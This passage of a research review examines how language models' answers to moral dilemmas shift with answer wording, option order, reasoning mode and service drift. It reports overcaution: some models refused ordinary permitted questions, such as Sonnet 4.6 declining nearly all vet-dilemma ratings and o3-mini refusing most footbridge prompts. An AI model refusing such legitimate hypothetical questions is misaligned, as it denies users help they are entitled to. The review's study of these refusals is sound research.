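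A direct check on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, showed that s is not the sampling temperature. Researchers can read the probabilities these models assign to each answer, and those closely matched the frequencies of the sampled answers. The match implied an effective temperature of 1.00 for Nemotron and 0.90 for Qwen, near the setting of 1. But s was 0.30 and 0.27, and it fell by about half when the models reasoned. The value of s affects how a moral leaning becomes a probability for each answer, and temperature then affects how that probability becomes an answer. Lowering the temperature would therefore make a model's answers vary less without changing how strongly the wording influences the model.

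### What changed when the models reasoned

The table gives Huang's results for ordinary yes-or-no questions with the options in the order "yes or no". The total, b, is the sum of the word and position columns, apart from rounding. A negative number in the position column means a pull toward the answer printed last. The token figures are medians for these questions alone.

| Model | Setting | Reasoning tokens | Total | Word | Position |
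|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 0 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8,000-token budget | 611 | −0.42 | −0.28 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | off | 0 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,000-token budget | 443 | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 | off | 0 | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | maximum | 181 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 0 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
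| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8,000-token budget, low effort | 7 | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | maximum | 570 | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 0 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | high | 136 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | none | 0 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | low | 68 | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | high | 226 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | none | 0 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
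| GPT-5.6 Luna | low | 0 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | high | 0 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

The three models at the top improved most. On the prompts shared by both settings, b moved toward zero by 0.31 in Haiku 4.5, 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5, and both the word and position parts of the bias contributed to the change. The share of "no" answers fell from 95% to 61% in Sonnet, from 87% to 71% in Haiku and from 66% to 52% in Opus. Haiku still leaned heavily toward "no" after about 600 tokens of reasoning.

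Reasoning also weakened the preference for particular labels. Opus 5 chose "B" in 66% of the lettered questions without thinking and in 49% with maximum reasoning. Huang tried 13 pairs of labels, from arbitrary marks to the words for yes and no in four languages, and found that the preference generally grew as the labels came closer to real yes-and-no words. In most of the Claude and GPT comparisons, this pattern disappeared once the models actually reasoned. Luna was the exception. The two Gemini models ran at only one setting each, so their results can't show whether reasoning removes the pattern.

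At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6 lost nearly all of its position bias, but the pull of the word remained. Part of that remaining pull came from how a program read the answers. At maximum effort the model often put its "yes" or "no" in bold with a full stop inside the markup, so the program's strict rules rejected 2,400 of its 6,912 answers. Slightly looser rules recovered all but one of them. Including these answers changes the word pull from −0.16 to −0.11, compared with −0.15 without thinking, and the difference between maximum effort and no thinking could still be zero. The position result is the same under both sets of rules.

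In GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning created a bias toward "yes". The model started close to neutral, leaned toward "yes" at low effort, and leaned less strongly at high effort. Easy dilemmas don't explain the near-neutral start, since 17 of the 18 were close calls for this model. Its verdict attachment on lettered questions similarly rose from +0.22 to +0.32, then fell to +0.12. Comparing only low and high effort would show the bias shrinking but miss its initial increase. Among the open models, Nemotron also had a larger yes-no bias with reasoning than without it.

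Luna's total hardly moved, while its verdict attachment on the lettered questions fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. Huang presents this as a case in which the total hides an improvement. A simpler explanation for part of the contrast is that Luna reasoned much less on the yes-or-no questions. At high effort it wrote no reasoning on 62% of them, compared with 21% of the lettered ones. A model that mostly answered as before would be expected to have a flat total, so this result is little evidence of how reasoning would affect Luna's plain yes-or-no answers.

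Reasoning changed some models' moral leanings too. On the rating scales, high effort moved GPT-5.4-mini and Luna by about 0.19, and GPT-5.5 by 0.10, toward the action that weighing costs and benefits favors. None of the Claude models moved by more than 0.04. For the GPT models, comparing settings therefore mixes changes in susceptibility to wording with changes in moral leanings. A dilemma that was a close call at one setting may also not be one at another.

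### A weaker pull or sharper verdicts

The fitted values of m and s explain the smaller totals. In Haiku 4.5, the pull of the word fell by 59%, from 0.42 to 0.17, but the zone of wavering narrowed about as much, from 0.38 to 0.14, so the ratio of the two stayed at 1.1 to 1.2. By the formula for an exact tie, wording would change Haiku's verdict on a perfectly balanced dilemma by about 50 percentage points without thinking and 54 with it. Thinking narrowed the range of dilemmas on which the word matters but left its effect at the center of that range about the same. By contrast, the corresponding effect of position fell from 43 points to about 22, so reasoning did weaken that pull relative to the model's decisiveness.

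For Sonnet 4.5, the ratio for the word also dropped, which suggests a real weakening. But the model's "no" answers without thinking were so lopsided that Huang trusts only the direction of the pull in that fit, not its size.

Opus 5's result is harder to interpret. At maximum effort its s was only 0.03, so the model switched almost at once from firm opposition to firm support as θ crossed zero. Only seven of the 18 dilemmas were close enough to provide much information about the pull. The near-zero total could mean that wording no longer affects Opus, or that few of these dilemmas lay within the narrow zone where it still does. Users with clear-cut problems benefit in either case, though those with closely balanced ones may not.

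The sharper verdicts would also explain much of a shift in Opus 5's yes-or-no answers. With reasoning, the stance z in those answers moved 0.32 toward the action, although the model's average rating barely changed (−0.02). At maximum effort, 13 of its 18 ratings were positive, several only slightly. A more decisive model turns such slight support into a nearly certain "approve". Majority voting can have the same effect near a tie.

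A model can also have a small total for reasons unrelated to reasoning or robustness. Gemini 3 Flash had a b of only −0.03, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. It strongly endorsed several sacrifices that the other models rejected. On one dilemma set in Rwanda, its rating was +0.99, while the other models averaged about −0.67. According to the fit, its total was small because its views were extreme and it had two opposing pulls, one toward the word "no" and one toward the answer printed first. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had an even smaller total, and nearly every dilemma was a close call for it. That is much better evidence of robustness, although the interval for its pull (−0.12 to +0.09) does not rule out a modest bias.

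### Reasoning requested and reasoning delivered

Several of the settings produced little or no reasoning. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of its calls and Luna wrote none on 60.5%. Sonnet 4.6 reasoned almost as little as Sonnet 5. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Haiku 4.5 wrote a median of 639 across all its calls. Sonnet 4.6 had the same budget but wrote a median of only seven; Huang had also set its effort level to low. Reporting only the requested settings would therefore overstate how much Sonnet 4.6 reasoned.

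The seven-token setting is a useful control because Sonnet 4.6 did almost no reasoning in it. The model's position bias still fell by about half, from −0.13 to −0.06, and the interval for the change excludes zero. Something else about the setting must therefore have contributed. Switching on the budget added 29 tokens of input that the test prompts did not contain, and it also changed the model's refusals. Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of 480 rating questions about the vet dilemmas with thinking off and none of them with the budget on.

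Sonnet 5 produced essentially no reasoning at its low setting, yet the stance in its yes-or-no answers differed by 0.09 from its stance with thinking off, again with an interval that excludes zero. Differences of that size between two settings are therefore weak evidence that reasoning had an effect.

The results may also depend on when the model was tested. In August, Huang repeated some of the questions that Sonnet 4.6 had answered in June, under the same model name. With thinking off, a measure of its order effect shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, while a measure of its yes-no bias stayed at −0.273. The comparison of order effects uses only 11 matched groups of questions, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. At low effort, the model wrote some reasoning for 59% of the June samples and none of the August ones. According to Anthropic's documentation, the weights behind a model name are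 fixed, but the systems that serve the model may change.

This drift could account for some of the main result on Sonnet 4.6. Position bias fell by 0.13 between the thinking-off and maximum-effort answers, on matched prompts under the strict rules, but Huang collected the maximum-effort answers about two weeks later. The thinking budget's other effects show that a change of setting can also account for some of the fall. The finding that the word pull persists is more secure in this respect, because the corresponding measure did not drift.

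### Letting the model answer in its own words

If the bias comes from the words, letters and positions of the answer options, one remedy is to let the models answer freely. Huang told them to choose one course of action and state it in their own words, without "yes", "no" or a letter. A second model then recorded which course each reply supported, or that it supported neither. Huang used 12 versions of this request and tested 21 of the 23 configurations, including several with thinking off.

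The models rarely avoided the question by discussing both sides. Two transcriber models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, recorded the same definite verdict for 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They disagreed on 159 replies, always about whether the reply had committed to a course at all. Swapping the order of the options in the transcribers' instructions, or giving the options neutral labels, never reversed a definite verdict.

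Huang also read 120 replies, chosen to include the hardest cases, without seeing the transcribers' verdicts. Where both recorded a definite verdict, Huang always agreed with the Anthropic transcriber and disagreed with the OpenAI transcriber once. They agreed less often on whether a reply gave a definite verdict at all. When those disagreements are counted too, Huang matched the Anthropic model on 88% of the replies and the OpenAI model on 78%. Transcription is therefore reliable for the direction of a verdict, but an application that used it would still need a rule for noncommittal answers.

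Free-text verdicts ranked the dilemmas much as the numerical ratings did, with a median correlation of 0.87 across configurations. The stance from balanced yes-or-no questions agreed with free text equally well. The advantage of free text is clearest where the yes-or-no answers are worst. For Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, free-text verdicts correlated with the ratings at 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the balanced yes-or-no stance. Having that model answer in free text may therefore achieve a good part of what reasoning did, with less computation.

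These correlations are limited evidence of invariance because they compare averages over 12 versions of the request, and a model could have a sensible average while reversing its verdict between individual versions. Removing the answer code eliminates the bias toward "no" or "B", but slanted wording elsewhere in the question can still affect the reply. Huang kept the text of each story fixed.

### How far the results extend

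Each comparison uses at most 18 dilemmas, which cover only about a dozen distinct situations. Four stories, including those about medicine, ransom and assisted suicide, appear twice, once as an action and once as an omission, and a fifth, about an endowment, appears three times. Huang's uncertainty intervals treat the 18 dilemmas as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. In a simulation by Huang, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so about 90% of the time on average and 63% of the time in the worst case.

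The intervals also aren't corrected for the number of comparisons. Of 276 effects of word, label, position and verdict, 139 had intervals that excluded zero, while chance alone would produce about 14, so biases of this kind almost certainly exist. Individual effects of a few hundredths, including most of the changes in GPT-5.5, are less certain. The drops in Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5 are several times larger than any of these problems could explain.

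The dilemmas come from published materials based on historical events, and the models may have met them in training. Huang therefore tried ten new dilemmas on Haiku 4.5 without thinking, five of them about uses of AI. Before anyone had decoded the yes-or-no answers, the formula used the earlier fits and the new ratings to predict a word pull of −0.44 and a position pull of −0.37. The observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. The biases clearly carry over to other dilemmas, but the result is weaker evidence for the formula itself. Assuming the old average would have predicted the position pull better, and the predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only weakly with the outcomes (0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position). This limited support for the formula is a reason for caution about Haiku's estimated 50-point effect at a tie.

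All of this work is by a single author, and almost all the evidence on reasoning comes from switching between "approve" and "oppose". When Huang instead asked about the alternative course of action, the bias grew, from a total of −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. These questions are closer to those of Cheung and colleagues, and to what a person seeking advice might ask. Huang ran this version on three models, all with reasoning off, so whether reasoning also shrinks the larger bias is untested.

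## The trolley and footbridge questions asked in four wordings

Huang kept the text of each story fixed and varied the question that followed it. Himmelreich, in an experiment on the trolley and footbridge dilemmas, also varied whether the prompt told the story. He compared two OpenAI reasoning models with two older OpenAI models that answer without reasoning.

In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967, pulling a lever diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, which Judith Jarvis Thomson added in 1976, the only way to save the five is to push a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Either act kills one person and saves five, so utilitarians tend to endorse both, while their critics often reject the push.

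### One prompt and a claim about reasoning

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini about each dilemma 1,000 times. The prompt named the dilemma without describing it: "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" They instructed the model to answer only "yes" or "no" and to give the number of people who would die, to check that it had understood the case.

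The reasoning model, o1-mini, answered "yes" far more often than GPT-4o on both dilemmas. On the footbridge question, GPT-4o never answered "yes", while o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time and gave no clear answer in another 40.5% of cases. Pfeffer and colleagues called this a systematic shift toward utilitarian answers. They suggested that a more logical model may base its answers more readily on counting lives than on respecting rights, because rights are harder to turn into a calculation.

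The three researchers also suggested that o1-mini used its extra processing to produce more stable answers. Its answers to the trolley question were nearly unanimous, but this shows only that there was little random variation when the same prompt was repeated. The researchers acknowledged that they had not varied the prompt.

### The same prompt in March 2026

Himmelreich repeated the experiment with the same prompts, dated version of GPT-4o and default settings. OpenAI had shut down o1-mini in October 2025, two months before the original paper appeared, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. Himmelreich therefore used o1-mini's closest successor, o3-mini, and the larger reasoning model o3, and added GPT-4o-mini, a small model without reasoning.

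The table gives the percentages of "yes", "no" and no clear answer, in that order. The last figure includes both refusals and replies that discussed the dilemma without choosing.

| Model | Experiment | Trolley | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Pfeffer and colleagues | 41.5 / 30.7 / 27.8 | 0.0 / 89.0 / 11.0 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | Pfeffer and colleagues | 99.2 / 0.0 / 0.8 | 40.1 / 19.4 / 40.5 |
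| GPT-4o | Himmelreich | 30.3 / 20.7 / 49.0 | 0.1 / 96.1 / 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Himmelreich | 99.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 7.7 / 92.3 / 0.0 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | Himmelreich | 100.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 8.1 / 88.5 |
| o3 (reasoning) | Himmelreich | 87.2 / 0.0 / 12.8 | 10.2 / 37.1 / 52.7 |

On the trolley question, GPT-4o again differed from the reasoning models, while GPT-4o-mini resembled them. On the footbridge question, however, the newer reasoning models mostly refused to answer, and when they did answer, their answers were more often "no" than "yes".

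These refusals probably have little to do with ethics. Pfeffer and colleagues attributed o1-mini's refusals to filters against violent content. Himmelreich found in their data that o1-mini treated the footbridge question as a real crisis in 28 replies and directed the user to mental health services, but never did so for the trolley question.

### Four ways of asking

Nine days later, Himmelreich put four wordings of each question to the four models, 100 times each:

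- original: the prompt of Pfeffer and colleagues;
- reversed order: the same prompt with "No or Yes" in place of "Yes or No";
- described: an account of the scenario and of what happens under each choice, followed by "Should I pull the lever?" or its footbridge equivalent;
- permissible: the name of the dilemma only, followed by the question whether the act is "morally permissible".

Each cell again shows the figures for "yes", "no" and no clear answer. With 100 calls per cell, each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

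| Dilemma | Model | Original | Reversed order | Described | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | GPT-4o | 14 / 17 / 69 | 14 / 14 / 72 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 1 / 0 |
| Trolley | GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 88 / 12 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Trolley | o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Trolley | o3 (reasoning) | 86 / 0 / 14 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 97 / 1 / 2 |
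| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
| Footbridge | o3-mini (reasoning) | 2 / 12 / 86 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
| Footbridge | o3 (reasoning) | 5 / 40 / 55 | 6 / 66 / 28 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

On the trolley question, GPT-4o's "yes" rate ranged from 14% to 100% across the four wordings, while the reasoning models' rates stayed between 86% and 100%. On the footbridge question, o3-mini's rate ranged from 2% to 71%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0%.

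Himmelreich writes that no wording of the trolley question led the reasoning models to refuse or avoid it, but the supplementary tables contradict this. On the original wording, o3 refused 12 times in 100 and was evasive twice, and it had refused at about the same rate in the larger run. It said "no" only once in 400 calls, so the spread in its "yes" answers, from 86% to 97%, comes almost entirely from how often it answered. A refusal still matters to someone who wants advice, but it is not a change of verdict, so if anything o3's verdicts look more stable.

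### How much of the effect is refusal

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low "yes" rate on the trolley question to safety refusals triggered by the phrase "Should I". The results support this only in part, because neither the phrase nor the lack of a scenario description was enough alone to stop GPT-4o from answering. It failed to give a clear answer in about 70% of cases when the prompt combined "Should I" with just the name of the dilemma. It always answered when the prompt asked "Should I" but described the scenario. It also nearly always answered when the prompt gave only the name but asked "Should you pull the lever?", an extra wording Himmelreich tried on the trolley question. The original prompt's request for a death toll may also have contributed, since the other wordings, as printed, leave it out.

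The refusals do not account for the whole gap. On the original wording, GPT-4o gave 31 clear answers, and only 14 of them (45%) were "yes", compared with 100% when the prompt described the scenario. If the missing answers had split the same way, the gap would have been 55 points instead of 86. Even if they had all been "yes", it would have been 17.

The "Should you" wording helps to decide between these possibilities because it nearly eliminated non-answers. With this wording, GPT-4o said "yes" 38% of the time and "no" 59%, so it probably would not have said "yes" uniformly in the cases it refused. Its answers were mixed when the "should" question relied on it to recall the dilemma, and became consistent when the dilemma was described.

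Reversing the printed order of the footbridge question made the reasoning models refuse less often, and nearly all the extra answers were "no". The "no" rate rose from 40% to 66% for o3 and from 12% to 46% for o3-mini, while their "yes" rates hardly changed. Counting only the "no" answers would therefore make the drop in refusals look like a change of moral view, and counting only the "yes" answers would hide the drop.

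Pfeffer and colleagues dropped the refusals in one of their charts and computed percentages from the remaining answers. This works only if the model would have answered the refused questions in the same proportions. For o3-mini on the original footbridge wording, it would also leave 14 answers.

### "Should" and "permissible"

An act can be permissible without being something one ought to do, so a model can consistently answer "no" to "Should I pull the lever?" and "yes" to "Is it morally permissible?" GPT-4o's rise from 14% to 99% between those two wordings is therefore weaker evidence of a framing effect than its rise from 14% to 100% when the prompt described the dilemma instead of only naming it, because the description added no new facts.

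On the footbridge question, GPT-4o-mini almost always rejected "Should I push?" but called pushing permissible 92% of the time. Those answers are consistent with each other, but they probably don't reflect a considered position, because the model said "Yes" on the trolley question even when "Yes" meant leaving the lever alone. Changes in moral vocabulary seem to affect people less. In a 2010 experiment, *Wording effects in moral judgments*, online participants judged 15 cases using one of four adjectives. They were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy", but the differences were small. The experiment did not compare "should" with "permissible".

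Anything one should do must also be permissible, so a model should call pushing permissible at least as often as it says the user should push. Both reasoning models broke this rule on the footbridge question, so at least some of their verdicts depended on how the question was presented. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini said the user should push the person 71% of the time, but when the prompt only named it, o3-mini called pushing permissible 53% of the time. For o3, the figures were 43% and 9%. Refusals don't explain either gap, because o3-mini refused neither question and o3's 9% would rise only to 12% if every non-answer counted as a "yes".

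The reason may be that the name makes the model recall the standard discussion of the dilemma, in which most people refuse to push, while the description leads the model to reason from the numbers given. Himmelreich included the described wording out of a similar worry that the bare name might trigger a memorized response. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because OpenAI does not show the reasoning that o3 and o3-mini write.

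### Stable on one dilemma, unstable on the other

Himmelreich summarizes the trolley results as showing that reasoning leads to robustness. The results are good evidence that the two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, had a real verdict on that question. When Himmelreich asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?" with the answers "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever", o3-mini chose to pull every time, while o3 chose to pull 89 times in 100 and gave no clear answer the other 11 times.

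On the footbridge question, however, GPT-4o without reasoning gave the same answer in every wording, while the reasoning models changed their answers with the wording. Testing only the trolley question would therefore suggest that reasoning makes verdicts more robust to wording, while testing only the footbridge question would suggest that it makes them less robust.

Huang's formula, in which wording matters mostly near a tie, offers a simpler explanation of both results. The reasoning models leaned strongly toward pulling the lever, and GPT-4o leaned strongly against pushing the person. O3-mini seems to have been nearly undecided about the footbridge, at 53% and 71% on the two wordings it always answered. If this explanation is right, a verdict's stability depends on how close the model is to undecided, and the effect of wording could be the same with or without reasoning. Four wordings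 of two dilemmas are too few to estimate that effect, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

The comparison is also between different models, rather than one model with its thinking mode switched on and off. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both answer without reasoning, yet they were 86 points apart on the original trolley prompt, as far apart as GPT-4o and o3-mini. So a difference that large between a reasoning model and another model need not come from reasoning. Himmelreich also doesn't report how much the models actually reasoned, so it is unknown whether o3 reasoned more about the footbridge than about the lever, or less when it refused.

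All four models come from OpenAI. Himmelreich ran the original prompt on 16 models from four companies, but the paper analyzes only OpenAI's. The models were told to answer "yes" or "no", so a model that treats a case as too close to call can express this only by disobeying. The non-answers therefore mix hesitation with filtering and with questions about which version of the dilemma the user means.

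### The same prompt nine days apart

Because both rounds of testing included the original trolley prompt, Himmelreich noticed that GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers fell from 30% on March 5 to 14% on March 14. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the rate had been steady in the first session, at 30.0% to 30.4% in each quarter of the calls.

Most of the change was in how often the model gave a clear answer. The share of replies without one rose from 28% in the data of Pfeffer and colleagues to 49% on March 5 and 69% on March 14. Among the clear answers, "yes" made up 57%, 59% and 45%, but there were only 31 clear answers on the last date, so the final drop could be chance. This pattern fits Himmelreich's suggestion that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or some other part of the service around the model. The suggestion is hard to check because Himmelreich did not record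 the code that OpenAI returns with each reply to identify the system configuration. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how AI companies disclose changes to deployed models, notes that outsiders cannot directly tell whether such a shift comes from the model or from its deployment.

On March 14 both orders gave 14%. If Himmelreich had tested the original order only on March 5 and the reversed order only on March 14, the drift would have looked like a 16-point order effect. Drift cannot explain the effect of describing the scenario, because Himmelreich collected all the wordings on the same day and the difference was far larger than the drift.

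Testing a second model as a control would not have revealed the problem. In the seven other combinations of model and dilemma, the "yes" rate on the original prompt changed by about five points or less between the two dates, which is within the range expected by chance.

Drift can be larger over longer periods. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed within two months. The provider can point that model name at an updated version. GPT-4o's shift is more troubling for researchers because it occurred in a dated version, which they use to rule out such updates.

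Huang recommends repeating some identical questions before combining data from different dates, and alternating the wordings over time instead of finishing one before starting the next. Huang did not fully follow the second recommendation. Thirteen of the 23 configurations took a week or more to collect, largely one wording at a time, so some differences between wordings could partly reflect changes in the models' answers over time.

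Researchers have little time left to repeat Himmelreich's experiment with the same models. OpenAI plans to shut down o3-mini on October 23, 2026, o3 on December 11, 2026, and the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on January 14, 2027.

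## Thinking mode switched on and off in the same model

Himmelreich compared GPT-4o with o3, which are different models, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of reasoning. Switching thinking on and off within one model comes closer to isolating it, but Huang's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that changing the setting can change a model's answers even when the model writes almost no reasoning.

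In April 2026, Madur compared five models with thinking mode on and off, using 100 scenarios. Fifty were single cases: trolley problems, questions about values such as loyalty and sanctity, and current controversies such as predictive policing. Only the other 50 test invariance. Twenty of them formed ten pairs of paraphrases, and 30 formed ten triplets in which only the people's demographic details were meant to change.

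Each model responded to every scenario three times in each mode. Each response gave a verdict on whether the act was permissible, a level of confidence, the ethical theory applied and an explanation. The prompt required the verdict before the explanation, so with thinking off, the model wrote no reasoning before its verdict.

The table orders the models by how much they reasoned. Arrows run from thinking off to thinking on, and the last column gives the share of all scenarios where the majority verdict differed between the two modes.

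| Model | Thinking setting | Mean reasoning tokens | Consistent paraphrase pairs (of 10) | Inconsistent demographic triplets (of 10) | Verdicts that differed between modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,024-token budget | 33 | 10 → 9 | 1 → 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | medium effort | 84 | 9 → 9 | 2 → 1 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | low, compared with minimal | 532 | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | on | 912 | 10 → 9 | 3 → 1 | 8% |
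| Qwen3.5 | on | 2,639 | 10 → 10 | 2 → 1 | 9% |

### Ten pairs of paraphrases

Consistency across paraphrases was between 0.90 and 1.00 for every model in both modes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each had ten consistent pairs with thinking off and nine with it on, and no model was more consistent with thinking on. Madur concludes that these models are much more robust to paraphrase than earlier work would suggest.

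Ten pairs per model are too few to show whether thinking helps or harms. Without thinking, no model failed more than one pair, so thinking could improve a score by one pair at most. For a difference to be significant at the 5% level, thinking would have to change the result on at least six of a model's ten pairs, all in the same direction. A perfect score is also weak evidence of robustness. A model that reversed its verdict on 10% of paraphrases would pass all ten pairs about 35% of the time, and one that reversed it on 25% would do so about 6% of the time.

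Pooling the models helps little. The number of consistent pairs fell from 48 to 46 out of 50, and those 50 are the same ten pairs answered by each of five models. Detecting a fall in the flip rate from 10% to 5% would take a few hundred pairs.

Most of the pairs were also easy. With thinking off, all five models agreed on the verdict for 18 of the 20 wordings. They disagreed on one wording about a friend's fraud and one about a transplant, and these two wordings account for both flips without thinking. If wording matters mainly when a model is nearly undecided, as Huang's formula implies, a better test would use more cases like those two.

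### Changing who the people are

A triplet counts as inconsistent if its three versions don't all get the same verdict. The share of inconsistent triplets fell from 0.30 to 0.10 in DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 0.20 to 0.10 in both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. Madur's abstract correctly counts three improved models, but the main results section names only DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.5. The Qwen3.5 result is in the discussion section.

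These changes are small in absolute terms. Across all five models, inconsistent triplets fell from nine to five. Even if thinking made four triplets consistent and none inconsistent, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

Another problem is that at least one triplet varies need along with class. In it, a parent takes food without paying. The first version describes an unemployed parent whose children have not eaten for two days, the second a working-class parent whose paycheck is late, and the third a middle-class professional who simply doesn't pay. DeepSeek without thinking excused the first two and condemned the third. Madur presents this as a typical example of demographic variation, but need is a standard moral reason for excusing theft, so the model had good grounds to distinguish the cases. DeepSeek would score better on this measure if thinking led it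 to excuse the professional too.

A fall in the total can also hide new inconsistencies. If a model goes from two inconsistent triplets to one, thinking may have fixed one, or it may have fixed both and made another inconsistent. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compares each model's answers to pairs of prompts that differ in a demographic detail, and counts the flips that thinking resolves separately from those it creates. According to its subtitle, reasoning tokens resolve some biases but create more. In one example, the model treats both people alike without thinking and differently with it, and the biased step appears in the written reasoning.

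If both modes were equally noisy, chance would create and resolve flips in about equal numbers. An excess of created flips therefore means thinking added bias or randomness. The excess also weakens Madur's advice, based on those few triplets, that switching reasoning on is a defensible default where fairness matters.

### A different verdict is not an unstable one

Switching thinking on changed between 1% and 9% of the majority verdicts in Madur's experiment. This percentage does not measure invariance. For example, a model could call an act permissible under two wordings with thinking off, and impermissible under both with thinking on. Both verdicts would change between modes, but each mode would be stable under rewording. A model could also give the same answers in both modes and be equally sensitive to wording in each.

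Some of the changes between modes are probably noise, since repeated samples disagreed on up to seven scenarios. If a model chose between two verdicts at random with equal odds, three samples would disagree 75% of the time, and the majorities of two sets of three would differ 50% of the time. Seven scenarios with disagreement could therefore produce up to about five changed majorities without any change of mode. DeepSeek had eight changes and Qwen had nine, so thinking probably altered a few of their verdicts, but it may not explain every change.

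Madur also found that the ethical theory a model named changed on 9% to 19% of scenarios, more often than its verdict did, and concluded that reasoning more often relabels the rationale than changes the answer. But the models chose among six theories and only two verdicts, and the named theory also varied between repeated samples on 4 to 22 scenarios, so much of the relabeling could be noise too.

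Thinking seemed to increase agreement between the models on the 21 scenarios where at least one had dissented with thinking off. The average number of agreeing pairs of models, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Some of that rise is expected because Madur selected these scenarios for their disagreement in one mode, and chance disagreements tend not to recur. With thinking on, a model dissented on four of the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous. Agreement between models also doesn't establish robustness, because all five could give the same verdict and still change it when the question is reworded.

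A study of medical decisions found larger differences between modes. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked seven models, with thinking on and off, which of two patients should get a kidney they both needed. One patient had a habit, such as smoking, that may have contributed to the illness. The models could choose either patient or a random selection. They chose random selection in 81.5% of answers without thinking and 88.0% with it. Most of the rise came from two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the patient without the habit 32.8% of the time without thinking and 1.7% with it, while GPT-5.4-mini went from 58.9% to 46.1%.

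Human participants in the original experiment chose that patient 67.6% of the time, so thinking moved the models further from people's answers. A 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, reports a similar pattern in taboo cases, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI. Fast answers were closer to human intuitions, while reasoned answers tended to follow consequences or rules, sometimes compromising autonomy and privacy. The paper's abstract reports no test of whether rewording changes the verdicts.

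### How much thinking the switch adds

Claude wrote only a sentence or two of reasoning per call, so its nearly unchanged verdicts are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Madur describes the settings as the lightest that each provider documents, although GPT-5.5 ran at medium effort. Gemini could still think a little in the baseline, so the baseline may already include any benefit from the first few tokens of reasoning.

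Across the models, the amount of reasoning doesn't predict the number of changed verdicts very well. GPT-5.5 changed 6% of its verdicts with 84 tokens per call, and Gemini changed 1% with 532. The table covers only five models, which also differ in training, so it can't show how the effect depends on the length of the reasoning.

*Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) compares low and high reasoning depth within each model. It reports that in every model tested, robustness to adversarial changes was higher on average and less variable at high depth. Among these comparisons, this is the most favorable result for reasoning. But the paper's score measures resistance to adversarial pressure, not how often verdicts flip between harmless paraphrases, and the comparison is between low and high depth, not between reasoning and no reasoning. In Huang's experiment, GPT-5.4-mini's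 bias toward "yes" also shrank from low to high effort, but it was smallest with no reasoning.

### Framings that carry moral instructions

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 variants of the trolley problem under ten framings. The framing strongly affected the answers: on average, the models pulled the lever 82% of the time under one and 31% under another. That looks like extreme sensitivity to presentation, but nine of the ten framings told the model to be guided by a particular outlook:

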